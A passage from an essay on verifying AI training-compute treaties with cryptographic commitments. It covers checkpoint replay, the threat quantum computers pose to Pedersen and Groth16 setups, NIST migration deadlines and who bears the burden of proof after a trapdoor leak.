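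New commitments are still useful if the verifier sets a short deadline and asks its questions only afterwards. Each trainer must then settle on one version of its history without knowing which parts the verifier will compare with electricity bills, customs data or chip logs. If the trainers made new commitments every year, before any leak, the equality proofs would be sound, and a later leak of the newest trapdoor would put only the latest year's entries at risk.

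Replaying parts of the training run gives much stronger evidence, provided the trainer committed to the checkpoints with Merkle roots. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, a checkpoint with optimiser state takes about 4 terabytes, so saving one every 100 steps of a 100,000-step run takes about 4 petabytes. Replaying one interval would cost roughly a thousandth of the training budget, or $100,000 for a $100 million run. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer must also have committed to and kept the state of the data loader and every random component.

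An exact replay also needs the original type of chip, or software that reproduces its rounding. Without such software, a verifier repeating a 2027 run in 2045 would have to keep some old hardware working.

### A quantum computer would break every setup

Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would let a sufficiently large quantum computer calculate discrete logarithms efficiently. Running it on the two generators of a Pedersen scheme would reveal the trapdoor, even if the generators came from a public constant. Running it on a powers-of-tau string would reveal τ, no matter how many people had contributed factors and deleted them. Transparent parameters would be no safer than a ceremony against this attack, because both rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

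In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) call this an on-setup attack. The attacker needs the quantum computer only once and can then use the trapdoor on ordinary computers for as long as the parameters remain in use. Their example is Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide their origin. An attacker could withdraw more than they had deposited, and nobody would notice until the pool was empty.

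A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would stop Pedersen commitments from being binding, but their contents would stay hidden. It would reveal the contents of ElGamal commitments, which would remain binding. Merkle roots would survive because Shor's algorithm does not apply to hash functions. A tensor commitment with many generators would fail gradually. Computing one discrete logarithm would let a trainer change one entry in each row, or about 640,000 of the 405 billion weights in the Hyrax example. Each further logarithm would let the trainer change another column.

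### How close such a machine is

Researchers measure the size of an attack in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units built from many physical qubits, and in Toffoli gates, the logic operations that take up most of the running time. Most recent estimates are for secp256k1, the curve behind Bitcoin's signatures. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that estimates fell from about 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion gates in 2017 to at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates, or 1,450 and 70 million, in work by Babbush and colleagues. They estimate that the attack would take 18 to 23 minutes on superconducting hardware with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits.

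Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof that their secret circuit gave correct results on 9,000 random inputs. The proof uses a zkVM and Groth16, so it also depends on a trusted setup. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) has since published circuits with slightly fewer gates, so nobody has to rely on the proof alone.

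The estimates are still falling. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recent design with 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million gates and splits the work into 102 shorter runs, each needing at most 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million gates. The total work is almost nine times that of three attempts with the original design, but errors have less time to accumulate in each run, so a less reliable machine would be enough.

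Slower machines with fewer qubits are more relevant here because someone attacking a treaty ledger can take weeks, rather than the minutes available for stealing a Bitcoin payment. Quantum Computing Report lists a proposal by the company Oratomic for about 26,000 physical neutral-atom qubits, which would need about ten days. The curves used for compact proofs are somewhat harder to attack. BLS12-381 has longer coordinates, which makes some of the quantum registers 50 percent larger, but Babbush and colleagues still expect the first machines able to break secp256k1 to break BLS12-381 too.

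No such machine exists yet. *Quantum Horizon* puts the largest devices of 2026 at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, with between ten and about a hundred logical qubits demonstrated. We can't predict from this gap when such a machine will be built. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the Google researchers warn against expecting gradual progress, because advances depend on overcoming particular barriers to scaling.

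### Migration dates and the life of a treaty

The US standards institute NIST proposed deprecating vulnerable cryptography after 2030 and banning it after 2035 (Regenscheid, 2026) in its draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). AppViewX's *A Closer Look at NIST’s Deadlines to Deprecate Legacy Encryption Algorithms* shows that only the 2035 date applies to common signatures with at least 128 bits of security. The document was still a draft in August 2026, according to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page. However, a US executive order has in effect made 2030 a deadline for the government's most important systems, according to the PostQuantum blog article *NIST IR 8547* (2024, updated June 2026).

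The dates cover signatures and key exchange, so no official deadline applies to Pedersen commitments or Groth16. But both rely on the same problem as those schemes, and their records have to last longer than most signatures. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces was in force for 31 years, and the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for more than 50. A ledger that opened in 2027 and lasted as long as the 1987 treaty would run until 2058, 23 years after NIST's proposed ban.

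The analysis by date also applies to quantum attacks, except that a ceremony's secret could have leaked on the first day, while a quantum attack could not have happened before the first machine capable of it existed. Entries opened and reliably dated in the late 2020s would therefore probably remain good evidence, even if a state secretly built such a machine some years later. Because a quantum computer could also forge the old signatures, the parties would have to secure the dates by hashing the whole ledger and saving the hash in many places. New signatures should use a quantum-resistant scheme, such as ML-DSA-44, one of NIST's new standards. Its signatures take 2,420 bytes each, which such a ledger can easily store.

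### Who benefits from the doubt

After a compromise, honest and dishonest trainers can both produce openings that pass. The legal effect depends on who has the burden of proof. If an agreement requires the trainer to prove that it stayed within the limit, an honest trainer loses its proof of compliance. It may have no other evidence, because the procedure with separate windows lets it delete its files once the verifier has accepted them. A signed and dated acceptance from before the leak would protect the trainer, so the verifier should issue one for every window.

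If the authority has to prove a violation, as it normally does before imposing a fine, the doubt helps the violator. Suppose a trainer opened a total of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP under a limit of 3.0 × 10^25. If the trainer did not sign the opening, it can now accuse the regulator of inventing it. If the trainer did sign, the signature still proves what it admitted, because the trapdoor cannot be used to forge signatures. But the trainer can call the figure a clerical error and offer an opening of 2.9 × 10^25 that also passes. The verifier can reject the new opening only if it can show that the first one came before the leak.

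A violator that expects to be caught therefore has a reason to publish the trapdoor. Doing so would cast doubt on its rivals' entries as well as its own and hide who knew the secret first. A state that never had the trapdoor might also claim that the trapdoor had leaked. Other states can ask for evidence, since anyone who knows τ can prove that they know it without revealing it, using the same kind of proof that ceremony participants give. If no evidence appears, the claim may still be true, because whoever is using the trapdoor will keep quiet.

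The parties should agree on the consequences of a compromised setup before the ledger goes into use. They need a rule for choosing the date after which commitment openings no longer count, a list of the substitute evidence a trainer may offer, and a deadline for producing it. They should also agree that having relied on a failed setup is not in itself a violation.

Where no substitute exists, the remaining option is to send inspectors. States have little practice inspecting a suspected violator against its wishes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no state has ever invoked the challenge mechanism of the Chemical Weapons Convention.
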